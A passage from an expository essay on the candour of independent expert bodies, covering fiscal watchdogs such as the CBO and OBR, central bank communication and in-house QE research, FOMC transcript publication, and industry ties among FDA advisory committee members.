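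Formal rules may be a poor guide to which councils are strong. Strict legal safeguards are more common among councils created since 2007 than among older ones, such as the Dutch planning bureau, which dates from 1945 and relies on its reputation and long practice. But some of the newer councils lack the money and staff to use their rights, and governments have weakened others after criticism.

### The president's forecast and Congress's

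The United States offers a nearly permanent side-by-side comparison of the two kinds of forecast. The White House publishes an economic forecast with its budget, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has operated since the mid-1970s, publishes its own. The CBO is independent of the president, whose budget it assesses, but it depends on Congress, which funds it and whose leaders appoint its director. Congress and the president are often political rivals, whereas the sponsors of most European fiscal councils are not usually rivals of the governments those councils assess.

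Comparing White House and CBO forecasts directly is misleading because they rest on different assumptions. The White House assumes that Congress will pass the president's proposals and that they will work, while the CBO's main forecast assumes that current law stays as it is. A fairer comparison uses the reports in which the CBO estimates the effects of the president's proposals.

The budget that the Trump administration published in 2017 shows how far a government's forecasts can differ from its watchdog's. The White House expected growth to reach 3% a year and the budget to show a surplus of $16 billion in 2027. In *An Analysis of the President's 2018 Budget* (2017), the CBO put long-run growth at just under 2% and the 2027 deficit, under the same proposals, at $720 billion. Nearly all of the difference in the budget balance came from revenue, mostly because the White House forecast faster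 growth.

A single budget is only an example, and growth did reach about 3% in 2018, after a tax cut. The pandemic and several large tax and spending laws have since made the 2027 figures a poor test of either forecaster. The CBO regularly compares its past economic forecasts with those of successive administrations and with the average of private forecasters. It has found that all three are about equally accurate over short horizons, and that they shared their biggest mistakes, usually around recessions.

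The contrast between the single budget and the long record fits the idea that political pressure biases forecasts. In an ordinary year, the White House has little to gain from a growth forecast that private economists would dismiss. The gap opens when an administration has promised something that only fast growth can deliver, and it appears in long-range forecasts, which nobody can prove wrong for years. An average of short-term forecasts would mostly not show it.

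### Britain before and after 2010

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, wrote the official forecasts. *Treasury forecasts*, Ward-Proud's study for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, found that the Treasury's Budget forecasts tended to overestimate growth. In 2010 the government gave the job to the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Unlike most watchdogs, the OBR writes the official forecast itself, so its record is direct evidence on whether independent forecasters are less biased. The OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) says the change was meant to reassure people that the forecast reflects professional judgement rather than "politically motivated wishful thinking".

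The Office for Budget Responsibility's first year-ahead growth forecast missed by 1.4 points, against an average miss of 1.3 points for the Treasury since 1990, the journalist Conway noted in *OBR*. A difference of a tenth of a point on a single forecast means very little.

A better comparison came in 2023, when the OBR assessed the 27 forecasts it had made over 13 years against the Treasury's from the previous two decades. According to a government reply in parliament, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's and about as accurate as those of outside forecasters. The OBR was assessing its own work, but anyone can check forecasts against published outcomes. A more serious problem is that the two bodies forecast different years, so luck with the economy could have helped or hurt either one.

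The OBR's forecasts have been more accurate, but they still tend to be optimistic. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) describes a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing, and Ward-Proud found that the Treasury also tended to overestimate growth. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Chancellors' responses to economic news* examines official borrowing forecasts since 1982, a period that covers both bodies. It reports that borrowing has tended to come in towards the top of the range of forecasts, with an average error of 1.8% of national income.

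Much of the OBR's underestimate of borrowing comes from policy changes, which it does not control. Its forecasts take the government's stated policy as given, even when experience suggests that the government will change it. In March 2022 the OBR underestimated borrowing for the coming financial year by £29.3 billion. Policy changes after the forecast, mostly help with energy bills, added £52.1 billion to borrowing, while errors about the economy added only £5.7 billion. Other errors, mainly underestimated tax receipts, partly offset these increases.

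Although that year was exceptional, governments often set tight totals for future departmental spending and then raise them when they allocate the money. The 2023 evaluation describes this as a frequent source of difference between forecast and outcome, and puts the increase at the October 2021 Spending Review alone at £39.5 billion. A similar increase contributed to a larger miss in 2024–25, when borrowing was £152 billion, compared with £87 billion in a forecast made just before the year began, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Receipts were almost exactly as forecast, but spending was £64 billion higher, partly because of debt interest and welfare, and partly because a new government raised departmental budgets in autumn 2024.

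The chancellor no longer writes the growth forecast but still sets the spending plans, and the OBR has to build an honest forecast on them. The OBR can say that the plans look hard to keep, and it publishes scenarios to show how uncertain the numbers are. But the figure used to judge whether the government meets its own rules is still based on the plans.

Britain's OBR also depends on information from the ministry. Tax and spending officials in the departments produce the detailed forecasts, and the OBR's staff question them and can ask for changes. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs, but has not always received it. In an October 2024 review, the OBR found that the Treasury had not told it about some £9.5 billion of pressures on departmental budgets while the OBR was preparing its March forecast. The OBR said it would have forecast higher spending if it had known.

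In the OBR's latest forecast, the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, the three members of its committee state that they received everything they asked for and came under no pressure from ministers or officials to change a conclusion. The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers. Both help reveal interference, though the log would not show self-censorship.

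In 2026, at its own request, the Treasury saw only the final version of the forecast before new policy was added. In previous years it saw several interim versions. Seeing fewer drafts may give it fewer opportunities to press for changes to the forecast.

### The productivity forecast

The OBR's most persistent mistake has been about productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Productivity growth drives wages and profits, and so tax receipts. It slowed sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, and for years the OBR forecast a recovery that did not come. The OBR cut its forecast heavily in 2017, but in March 2025 it still expected growth to climb back to about 1.25% a year. According to *Trend setters*, from the Resolution Foundation think tank, the OBR justified this figure as roughly halfway between the average of 2.2% in the decade before the crisis and 0.5% in the decade after.

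In November 2025 the OBR cut the forecast again. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, a financial news report, reported that the OBR now expected trend growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising only to 1.0% in 2030. The OBR published the cut on the day of the Budget, when it was least convenient for the chancellor. According to the 2026 outlook, borrowing could be £40 billion higher if productivity growth were half a point lower than forecast. At that rate, a cut of a quarter of a point would add roughly £20 billion to borrowing, more than the £15 billion margin by which the government was meeting its main fiscal rule for 2029–30.

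The OBR's forecast errors are at least consistent with the idea that its long run of optimism was shielding chancellors from bad news. On average since 2010, it has underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points, but overestimated it by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead. Britain's fiscal rules apply to later years of the forecast, so a forecaster who wanted to please the Treasury would be optimistic about those years and could still be gloomy about next year.

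But outside forecasters, who have no need to please the chancellor, made the same mistakes as the OBR. The OBR's 2025 evaluation, quoted by the news service MNI, found "a common pattern of near-term pessimism and medium-term optimism" among British forecasters. This suggests they shared a belief that productivity would eventually return to normal. *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (2026), by economists at the University of Oxford, also blames the method. It argues that the OBR's model adjusts too slowly to permanent changes in the economy, and says that a simple alternative, averaging the previous two years, did substantially better before the pandemic. The economists are promoting their own technique, but their explanation doesn't require a political motive.

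The shared error is weaker evidence of frankness than it looks. The pull towards the consensus in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory could also produce it, and outsiders may rely on the official forecast. A committee that honestly expected a recovery would lower an optimistic forecast slowly, but so would one that suspected the truth and preferred to release the bad news gradually. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the committee's internal discussions of productivity from, say, 2019 or 2023.

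In September 2026, the Office for National Statistics published a new way of counting hours worked, which allows more fully for holidays. It raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% a year to 1.0%, or from about 6% to about 15% over the whole period. The OBR points out in its October outlook that some of its old forecasts now look less over-optimistic, and that the revised figure for past growth is close to the 1.1% a year it expects productivity growth to reach by 2031.

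A data revision can therefore shrink a forecaster's apparent bias without any change in its forecasts or the reasons for them. But this revision changes little for the budget. The new data show that people worked fewer hours, and they raise growth in output per worker only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. Pay and tax receipts depend on output per worker, so the optimism that mattered to chancellors remains almost as large as before.

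## Are independent central banks frank about governments, risks and themselves?

Central banks usually have stronger legal protection than fiscal watchdogs, including longer terms for their leaders and their own income. They should therefore find it easier to report bad news about the government's budget or the health of the banks. But they also have to judge whether their own policies work. Independence from ministers may not make them more candid about those policies, because a researcher who finds fault with them is likely to displease a manager inside the central bank.

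### Comments on government budgets

Public borrowing affects inflation and interest rates, so central bankers have a professional reason to talk about it. *Central bank communication on fiscal policy* (Catenaro, Vidal and colleagues, 2012) measured how often five central banks discussed fiscal policy, meaning taxes, public spending and borrowing, between 1999 and 2011. It used the minutes of their interest-rate meetings or, for the European Central Bank (ECB), the statement that opens the press conference on its decisions. About 12% of the ECB's statements concerned fiscal policy. The share was 2–4% at the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of Japan and the Bank of England, according to a summary in the trade journal Central Banking, *ECB communicates ‘intensively’ on fiscal policy, says paper*.

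The content also differed. The ECB told governments what they ought to do. The other banks, including Sweden's Riksbank, mostly said things a minister has little reason to resent. They mentioned foreign budgets, included their own government's plans in a forecast, or discussed government bonds as assets they buy and sell.

This pattern fits the idea that independence makes central bankers more outspoken. The ECB's independence is written into treaties that EU governments can change only unanimously, while Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's law with an ordinary vote. But the comparison is between one bank and four, and the ECB is unusual in other ways. Its member countries share a currency, so one government's deficit can become a problem for the others, and EU rules limit those deficits. The ECB can also criticise "member states" without naming one, whereas a Fed chair who criticises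 the federal budget is criticising the president and Congress. Five banks are too few to separate these explanations.

Central bankers who comment often on budgets may also have motives other than candour. Marozzi (2021) studied the ECB after it began buying government bonds on a large scale, which raised suspicions that it was helping governments to borrow. Marozzi argues that the ECB responded by sounding stricter about deficits to defend its independence. The strict signals then depressed output and inflation, so the ECB had to continue the bond buying for longer. The ECB's response, as Marozzi describes it, resembles Morris's theory, in which an adviser suspected of loyalty leans the other way to avoid appearing loyal.

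Larger studies find that independence changes the subjects central bankers discuss. Leek and Bischl (2024), in *How Central Bank Independence Shapes Monetary Policy Communication*, used a language model to classify speeches from 100 central banks between 1997 and 2023. They compared banks whose legal independence had just increased with banks where it had not. After an increase, central bankers talked less about monetary pressures and more about pressures from the financial system. Leek and Bischl interpret this as banks protecting their reputations against whichever pressure has become most important. *Four Facts about International Central Bank Communication*, a Riksbank working paper, reports that political pressure can shift what central bankers talk about, but less so at more transparent banks. Neither result shows whether the speeches became more accurate.

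Jerome Powell spoke more openly about the government when he was under pressure. At his final press conference as Fed chair in 2026, he warned that central bank independence was at risk and referred to "legal attacks" on the Fed. In the lecture *The Quiet Erosion of Central Bank Independence*, Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's board, presented it as remarkable that a sitting chair felt compelled to do this. But a chair who is about to leave has less to lose, so the episode is little evidence of what chairs will say mid-term.

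### Warnings about the financial system

Many central banks publish a financial stability report once or twice a year, describing threats to banks and markets. Candour is harder in these reports than in a growth forecast, because a blunt warning about a weak bank could start a run on it. This gives central bankers a legitimate reason for mild language, but many also have a self-interested one, because they supervise the banks in question.

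Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*, measured the tone of these reports for 30 countries between 2005 and 2017. An ordinary list of negative words would misclassify technical terms, so they built their own list. An early version had 391 words, 96 positive and 295 negative, according to Central Banking's *Fed authors construct 'financial stability sentiment' index*. The index is the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the total number of words in the report. For example, a 10,000-word report with 350 negative and 150 positive words would score 2%.

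The tone mostly followed conditions in the banking sector, and a more negative tone tended to come before banking crises, so the reports carry some information about danger. But an index of tone only compares reports with each other, so it cannot show whether their authors knew of worse problems and left them out.

The crisis of 2007–09 offers a more direct test. Wilkinson, Spong and Christensson (2010), in *Financial Stability Reports*, reviewed what the central banks of Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain had published before it. All four had generally identified the risks that later mattered, but underestimated how severe the crisis would be. It is unclear whether the reports reduced the damage. A follow-up from the same regional Federal Reserve bank, *What Can Financial Stability Reports Tell Us About Macroprudential Supervision* (2011), adds that the central banks struggled to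 get supervisors to act in time on the concerns in their reports. An IMF study, whose main title is also *Financial Stability Reports*, found that such reports often lacked a forward-looking view and paid too little attention to how financial firms depend on each other.

Central banks underestimated the crisis, but this is weak evidence of self-censorship because almost everyone else, including the IMF, did the same. It is still suggestive that they named risks without conveying how large they were. A central bank can name a risk fairly safely, since no reader can later prove the warning wrong, whereas a figure for likely losses would alarm markets at once and embarrass supervisors. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters similarly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. However, ignorance alone would produce the same reports, and only internal drafts from 2006 and 2007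 could show which explanation is right.

A central bank's place in government also affects its tone. Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021), in *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, compared the reports of 24 central banks with the way each country organises financial oversight. Central banks that sat on a committee with other agencies wrote more calmly once conditions had started to get worse, and their communications did more to prevent further deterioration. A bank that can privately warn the agencies with the power to act has less need to warn the public. A calm report may therefore reflect franker private discussions that its readers cannot see.

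### Central bankers studying their own bond buying

After 2008, with interest rates already cut almost to zero, central banks began buying huge amounts of government bonds and other securities, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). The purchases push up bond prices and so lower long-term interest rates, which should encourage borrowing and spending. Economists disagree about how well this works, and much of the research comes from the central banks that did the buying.

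Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, compared that research with work by outsiders. They searched two databases of economic papers for 40 keywords and followed the citations in both directions. They found 54 studies of the effect of QE on output or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area, all released before July 2018. Two teams of two economists separately recorded each study's main estimate, then settled their differences. About 60% of the 116 people who wrote the studies worked mainly for a central bank. Fabo and colleagues call the rest academics, although a few worked elsewhere.

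The purchase programmes differed in size, so the team rescaled every estimate to show the effect of buying bonds worth 1% of a country's national income.

| Result | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect on output | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Median peak effect on output | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Average peak effect on prices | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Median peak effect on prices | 0.15% | 0.04% |
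| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

If the effects grow in proportion to purchases, buying bonds worth 10% of national income would raise output by 2.8% based on the first group's average and by 1.1% based on the second's. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to rely on QE in the next recession.

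These studies are less closely matched than in a side-by-side comparison, because the researchers chose which programme to examine and how. Fabo and colleagues adjusted for the country, the number of authors and their experience, and still found that a paper written entirely by central bankers put the peak effect on output 0.15 points higher than one written entirely by academics. When they also adjusted for the programme studied, the gaps kept the same direction in all 36 versions of the calculation, but the number that were statistically significant at the 5% level fell from 25 to 17.

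Central bankers also relied more on models that build in assumptions about how households and firms behave, and less on models that mainly extract patterns from past data. The choice of model did not account for the gap in estimates. Central bankers were about 20 percentage points less likely to use the strictest common standard for statistical significance, though this difference was itself only borderline significant.

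The papers also differed in wording. Fabo and colleagues counted the adjectives in each paper's abstract, treating "sizable" and "large" as positive and "small" and "negligible" as negative, and subtracted the negative share from the positive share. An abstract with 20 adjectives, three positive and one negative, would score 0.10. Papers written entirely by central bankers scored 0.056 higher than papers by academics, which is 85% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much scores vary. Most of the difference remained among papers that reported effects of equal size, although it was weaker in some versions of the analysis. It disappeared when the team used two standard word lists instead of its own. The team gives a fair reason for distrusting the standard lists, one of which counts "argue" as a negative word, but the result depends on the list the team wrote.

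Fabo and colleagues found no sign that central bankers are most generous about programmes that their own bank ran. We would expect such a pattern if they were flattering their employers. The test was weak, however, because it relied on papers that studied several countries, and there were few of these.

### Promotion, approval and the Bundesbank

To see whether careers might explain the gap, Fabo and colleagues ranked central bank job titles on a six-point scale and looked at each author's next recorded career move. Their sample covered 27 people and 23 papers. Because some people wrote more than one paper, this gave 33 cases, of which 19 were promotions, 4 were demotions and 10 were moves with no change of rank. Estimating an effect on output one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, a little over half the step from economist to senior economist. The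 association was stronger for senior staff.

This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The link between large estimates and promotion held for estimates of output but not of inflation, and it became insignificant when the team added authors with no recorded move within five years. Ability or enthusiasm could also lead to both large estimates and promotion. Fabo and colleagues ruled out one such route by adjusting for whether a journal had published the paper.

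They also asked 54 heads of research how their banks handle economists' work, and 24 replied. In 17 of those banks, management at least sometimes assigns research topics. In 9, managers review every paper before release. In 16, the head of research always has to approve papers for release, and in 8 the bank's board gets involved at least sometimes. Much of this is ordinary quality control, and the survey does not show that any manager suppressed a result.

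One answer suggests how a bias could arise without anybody wanting one. In 18 of the 24 banks, management at least sometimes refuses to release a paper because its results are not robust or not significant. A policy like that would sift out studies that find QE did nothing, even if the managers had no opinion about QE. It could help to explain why every central bank paper found a significant effect on output. (The banks that answered only partly overlap with those whose economists wrote the papers, so this remains a guess.)

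The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is the most interesting comparison because its leaders publicly opposed the ECB's bond buying. If researchers lean towards their managers' views, Bundesbank researchers should find weaker effects than other central bankers do, and they did. Their average estimate of the total peak effect on output was 0.88 points below that of academics, while estimates from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points above it. In the small model from earlier, management prefers a high figure at most central banks and a low one at the Bundesbank, and the published results moved with that preference. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, which is far too few to establish a pattern.

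If managers did influence these results, formal independence did not prevent it, and may even have made matters worse. The Bundesbank is one of the most independent central banks in the world, but its economists still had bosses with strong views, and laws that keep ministers out of a central bank do not protect junior staff from its managers.

Fabo and colleagues do not claim that central bankers, rather than academics, are wrong. Economists who believe in active policy may choose to work at central banks while sceptics stay at universities, and each group would then find what it expects. Central bankers may also understand their own tools better. The first version of the study, from 2020, was subtitled "Conflicts of Interest in Economic Research", while the published version uses the more neutral "comparing findings of central bankers and academics". One of the four researchers worked at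 the ECB and another at Slovakia's central bank. The ECB released the study in its own working paper series, which counts in the ECB's favour.

### How much depends on a few large estimates

Weale and Wieladek (2023), two economists who had worked at the Bank of England, challenged the result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. They pointed out that the gap in estimates depends heavily on a handful of very large ones, all from papers with a high share of central bank authors. Suppose that five academics estimate effects of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, and five central bankers estimate the same effects except that their largest is 1.05. The averages are 0.10 and 0.28, but both medians are 0.10.

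Weale and Wieladek therefore repeated the calculations with two methods that give extreme values less influence. With the full set of adjustments, the gap in the peak effect on output fell from 0.15 points to 0.04 with one method and to zero with the other. For prices, it fell from 0.20 to 0.07 and 0.04. Almost none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The findings on wording and careers remained. Weale and Wieladek have an interest in the outcome because their own study of QE, which reported some of the largest effects, is one of the 54. They disclose its inclusion.

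The original team replied in a follow-up, also called *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2023). It argues that extreme values deserve less weight if they are mistakes, and that these are not obviously mistakes. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output all appeared in academic journals, and two of them had more than 300 citations each. The ten papers with the largest such effects all had at least one central bank author. Policymakers used these papers too. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then Fed chair, cited a Fed study estimating that the first two rounds of bond buying had raised output by almost 3%. The team also compared the two groups at 152 points in the range of estimates, from the lowest to the highest. Central bankers' estimates were higher at 151 of them, although the difference was usually not significant.

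This reply does not fully answer the criticism, because publication and citation show that a paper was influential, not that it was accurate. Both sides' numbers are compatible, since a typical central bank study of QE may differ only slightly from a typical academic one even if nearly all the very favourable studies come from central banks. That pattern matters for candour because central bankers can choose which studies to quote, and the public mostly hears about those.

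Other institutions that study their own work have had similar problems. Fabo and colleagues cite a 2016 outside review of research at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The review noted a tendency to support the "house view". They also describe a World Bank study which found that money in offshore accounts jumped after the bank paid out aid to poor countries. The study passed internal review, but senior officials reportedly blocked it, and the World Bank released it only after a long delay, in February 2020.

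### When the Fed agreed to publish its transcripts

All the evidence so far concerns what central banks publish. Because of a rare accident, researchers can also see how central bankers talk when they think nobody outside is listening.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Its members are the Fed's governors in Washington, whom the president nominates, and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks, who take turns voting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes, but staff had kept typed transcripts. The transcripts came to light in 1993 under questioning from Congress, and the Fed agreed to publish them and all future ones after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said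 when they knew their words would be published.

Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" and move the real argument elsewhere. The model in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) gives some support to this fear. In it, committee members care about their careers and want to look competent. A member loses little by raising a mistaken objection in private, but in public the mistake is on the record, so a member with doubts has more reason to go along with the chair.

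Meade and Stasavage recorded what members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said about Greenspan's interest-rate proposals, as well as how they voted. Members often objected aloud and then voted in favour, so votes alone would have missed most of the disagreement. After 1993, members became less willing to voice dissent.

Formal votes changed too, but mostly among governors. Calomiris (2020), citing counts by Thornton and Wheelock, reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of those dissents came after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years, while the rate for regional presidents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Both groups faced the same publication rule, so the rule cannot fully explain why governors almost stopped dissenting. Calomiris thinks that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before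 the meeting, as Greenspan predicted.

The change also skewed the public record. Governors who dissented usually wanted lower interest rates. Only 28% of their dissents were for tighter policy, compared with 78% of regional presidents' dissents. Once governors stopped dissenting, outsiders reading the votes after 1993 would have thought that nearly all the doubts inside the Fed were about rates being too low.

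### Better prepared, but more conformist

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) examined the transcripts in more detail in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. They used software that groups words into topics by which ones tend to occur together, then measured what each member talked about, how many numbers they mentioned and how often they spoke.

Hansen and colleagues compared new members with experienced ones because a simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would mix the effect of publication with those of other changes, such as the Fed's decision in 1994 to start announcing its interest-rate moves immediately. New members have reputations to build, so they should react more strongly to an audience. Suppose new members cited 5 figures per meeting before the change and 9 after, while experienced members went from 6 to 7. The estimated effect of publication is then (9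 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 3 figures. This method understates the total effect if publication also affected experienced members, as it probably did.

New members prepared better. When the committee discussed the economy, new members covered more topics and used more numbers. But when it discussed the interest-rate decision, they spoke up less often and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Hansen and colleagues call the first effect discipline and the second conformity.

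To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, the study measured each member's influence by checking whether topics that member raised turned up later in what other members said. New members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the gain outweighed the loss. But the measure counts only ideas that somebody voiced, so it misses any good objection that a member kept quiet about or took to Greenspan's office the day before the meeting.

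The University of Texas article *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide and persistent differences among the committee's policymakers, largely over how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. The committee still usually presents a united front, which the article attributes to the chair's unusual power over the final decision.

### Publishing findings and publishing deliberations

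The transcripts give some reason to doubt the advice that an independent body should publish everything. Members found it easier in private to disagree with the chair, ask basic questions or change their minds, though publicity made them check their facts and bring evidence. A committee that wants both frank debate and well-supported claims needs some private discussion and some public account of its reasons.

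The argument for publishing a body's findings is much stronger than the argument for publishing its discussions. If a ministry can block a report, the public may never learn what the experts concluded. Publishing the report while keeping the discussion private still gives the public the conclusion, and can also give them the evidence and any final disagreement. For example, the Migration Advisory Committee must publish significant disagreements among its members, which reveals that experts differed without recording every remark.

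Keeping discussions private, however, makes central banks harder to hold accountable. Researchers could measure the fall in dissent at the Fed only because they had transcripts from before 1993. Suspicions about central bank research on QE remain unresolved partly because there is no similar record of how managers handled the drafts.

The Bank of England chose a compromise after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Warsh recommended that its committee keep its early, exploratory discussion private but publish a transcript of its decision meeting after eight years. President Trump has since picked Warsh to succeed Powell as Fed chair. Ellen Meade, who co-wrote the study of dissent, expected Warsh to seek more open debate at Fed meetings in an interview with the journalist Kathleen Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. If the Fed copied the British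 arrangement, members could again disagree in private, but researchers would lose the part of the record that showed how much they disagreed.

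## Do drug advisers with industry ties give softer verdicts?

The outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have no Bundesbank-style management to please. Most are hospital doctors and university scientists who attend a meeting for a day or two. But drug companies pay many of them as consultants, speakers or researchers, and some own shares. The pressure most likely to soften their verdicts comes from the company whose drug is under review (m in the earlier model) rather than from the agency that convenes them (k).

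The FDA has about 30 such committees. It appoints standing members for up to four years and adds temporary members for particular meetings. At a meeting, the company and FDA staff present their data, members of the public speak, and the committee debates the FDA's questions. The committee then votes on some of them, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

The FDA makes the final decision, but it usually agrees with the advisory committee. Joseph Daval counted 262 matches in 298 cases between 2010 and 2021, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The FDA would have made many of those decisions without the committee's advice, because its staff and the committee look at the same data.

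Before each meeting, members list their financial interests on a form. If FDA staff find a conflict of interest, they either exclude the member or grant a waiver, for instance because the committee needs that person's expertise. The FDA therefore decides how dependent on drug companies its advisers can be.

In February 2005, a panel of 32 voted on three painkillers, including Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn from sale the year before. Ten members had industry ties. Members who had consulted for the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the panel would have recommended against two of the three drugs. But the *New York Times* looked into the members' finances because the result had surprised people, so the meeting may not be typical.

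### Comparing votes at the same meeting

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, checked whether the pattern was general. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises the FDA, and reviewed the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA excluded advisers from only 1% of their appearances.

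Of these meetings, 110 concerned specific products, and 76 of those included a usable yes-or-no vote. Lurie and colleagues took one question from each of the 76 and compared the votes of advisers with and without ties. This is close to a side-by-side comparison, since both groups heard the same evidence about the same drug. If 4 of 5 advisers with ties voted yes, for example, and 6 of 10 without ties did, the relative risk would be the ratio of those shares, 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. They pooled these ratios across meetings, leaving out unanimous votes because those show no difference between the groups.

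Advisers with ties to the drug's own maker were, if anything, less likely to vote for it (relative risk 0.74), but that figure rests on only 11 meetings and its margin of error runs from 0.39 to 1.39. Advisers with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.20, margin of error 1.12 to 1.28). A simulation in which advisers with competitor ties voted like their colleagues produced an expected 29.5 yes votes from them, compared with the 36 they cast.

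For any kind of tie, the relative risk was 1.10. Lurie and colleagues describe this as a 10% greater likelihood that the *meeting* would favour the drug, but the figure compares individual votes. Removing everyone with a tie would not have changed the majority at any of the 76 meetings.

The FDA objected that an adviser with money in a competitor should want the drug to fail. On that reading, a yes vote goes against the adviser's interest, and the study is evidence that money does not sway votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that any tie may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The FDA, unlike Lurie and colleagues, was asking whether advisers vote for their own financial gain, but candour depends on whether their verdicts are softer than the evidence warrants, whatever the reason.

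The agency then paid a contractor, Eastern Research Group (ERG), to extend the work. For *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) obtained Public Citizen's data, largely reproduced its results, and added meetings on drugs, vaccines and medical devices up to March 2008. That gave them 172 meetings with usable votes.

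The pattern was the same but weaker. The relative risk was 0.85 for ties to the maker and 1.13 for ties to a competitor, and neither differed significantly from 1. Advisers with competitor ties again cast significantly more yes votes than expected from the simulation, 95 against 82.5. Removing everyone with a tie would have changed the outcome at 7 of 139 meetings, mostly by creating or breaking a draw. Only one majority in favour would have become a majority against, in a 9–6 vote in May 2007 on the safety of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, for children under five.

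The contractor reported finding no evidence that advisers vote in favor of their financial interests. Its client had an obvious stake in that conclusion and had proposed the interpretation behind it. But the report also includes the numbers that support Lurie's reading.

### Ties to one company and ties to many

Both studies grouped advisers who worked only for the drug's maker with those who also worked for its competitors. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated them, using data on 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011.

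Members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If 60% of members without ties voted yes, that ratio would mean about 69% of members with ties only to the maker did. Kanter, who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, has also put the effect of a tie to the maker at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

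Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, not significant). The effect was strongest among members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone. Their odds ratio of 4.97 would, for example, raise the share voting yes from 60% to 88%.

This fits the small model if we add a separate influence for each company. An adviser who consults for five rival firms will probably keep getting work whatever happens to one drug. Someone who advises a single firm has more to lose by voting against its drug and may also have absorbed its view of the product. The firm may instead have chosen that adviser because they already believed in the drug, and voting records don't show whether this happened or the firm changed their mind.

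### What committees lose by excluding people

Companies often want to hire the most respected researchers in a field, so a committee that bars those researchers may have to make do with people who know less. This loss is difficult to measure, but Cooper and Golec (2019) tried in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval. With a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to do so. A working paper version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported "little significant evidence" that members vote in their financial interest.

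In Cooper and Golec's data, members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than financial ties did. In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers for members with conflicts of interest, which in effect excluded them. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval became more common, contrary to any expectation that the committees would become stricter.

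How much a loss of expertise matters depends on the kind of mistake it produces. Suppose that a committee's estimate of a drug's benefit is the average of its members' estimates. Each expert with industry ties overestimates the benefit by 0.3 on average, with random errors that have a variance of 0.2. Each independent member is less expert and has no bias, but their random errors have a variance of 0.4. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, so a single tied expert does better, at 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29 against 0.4. In a committee of ten, averaging divides the variance by ten but leaves the shared bias unchanged, so the expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 for the tied experts and 0.04 for the independent members.

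A large committee can therefore safely give up some expertise for independence, but only if its members' mistakes are unrelated. Less expert members might all rely on the company's presentation because they cannot find its flaws, and then they would share a bias too. We would then expect a rise in approval votes, which Cooper and Golec report.

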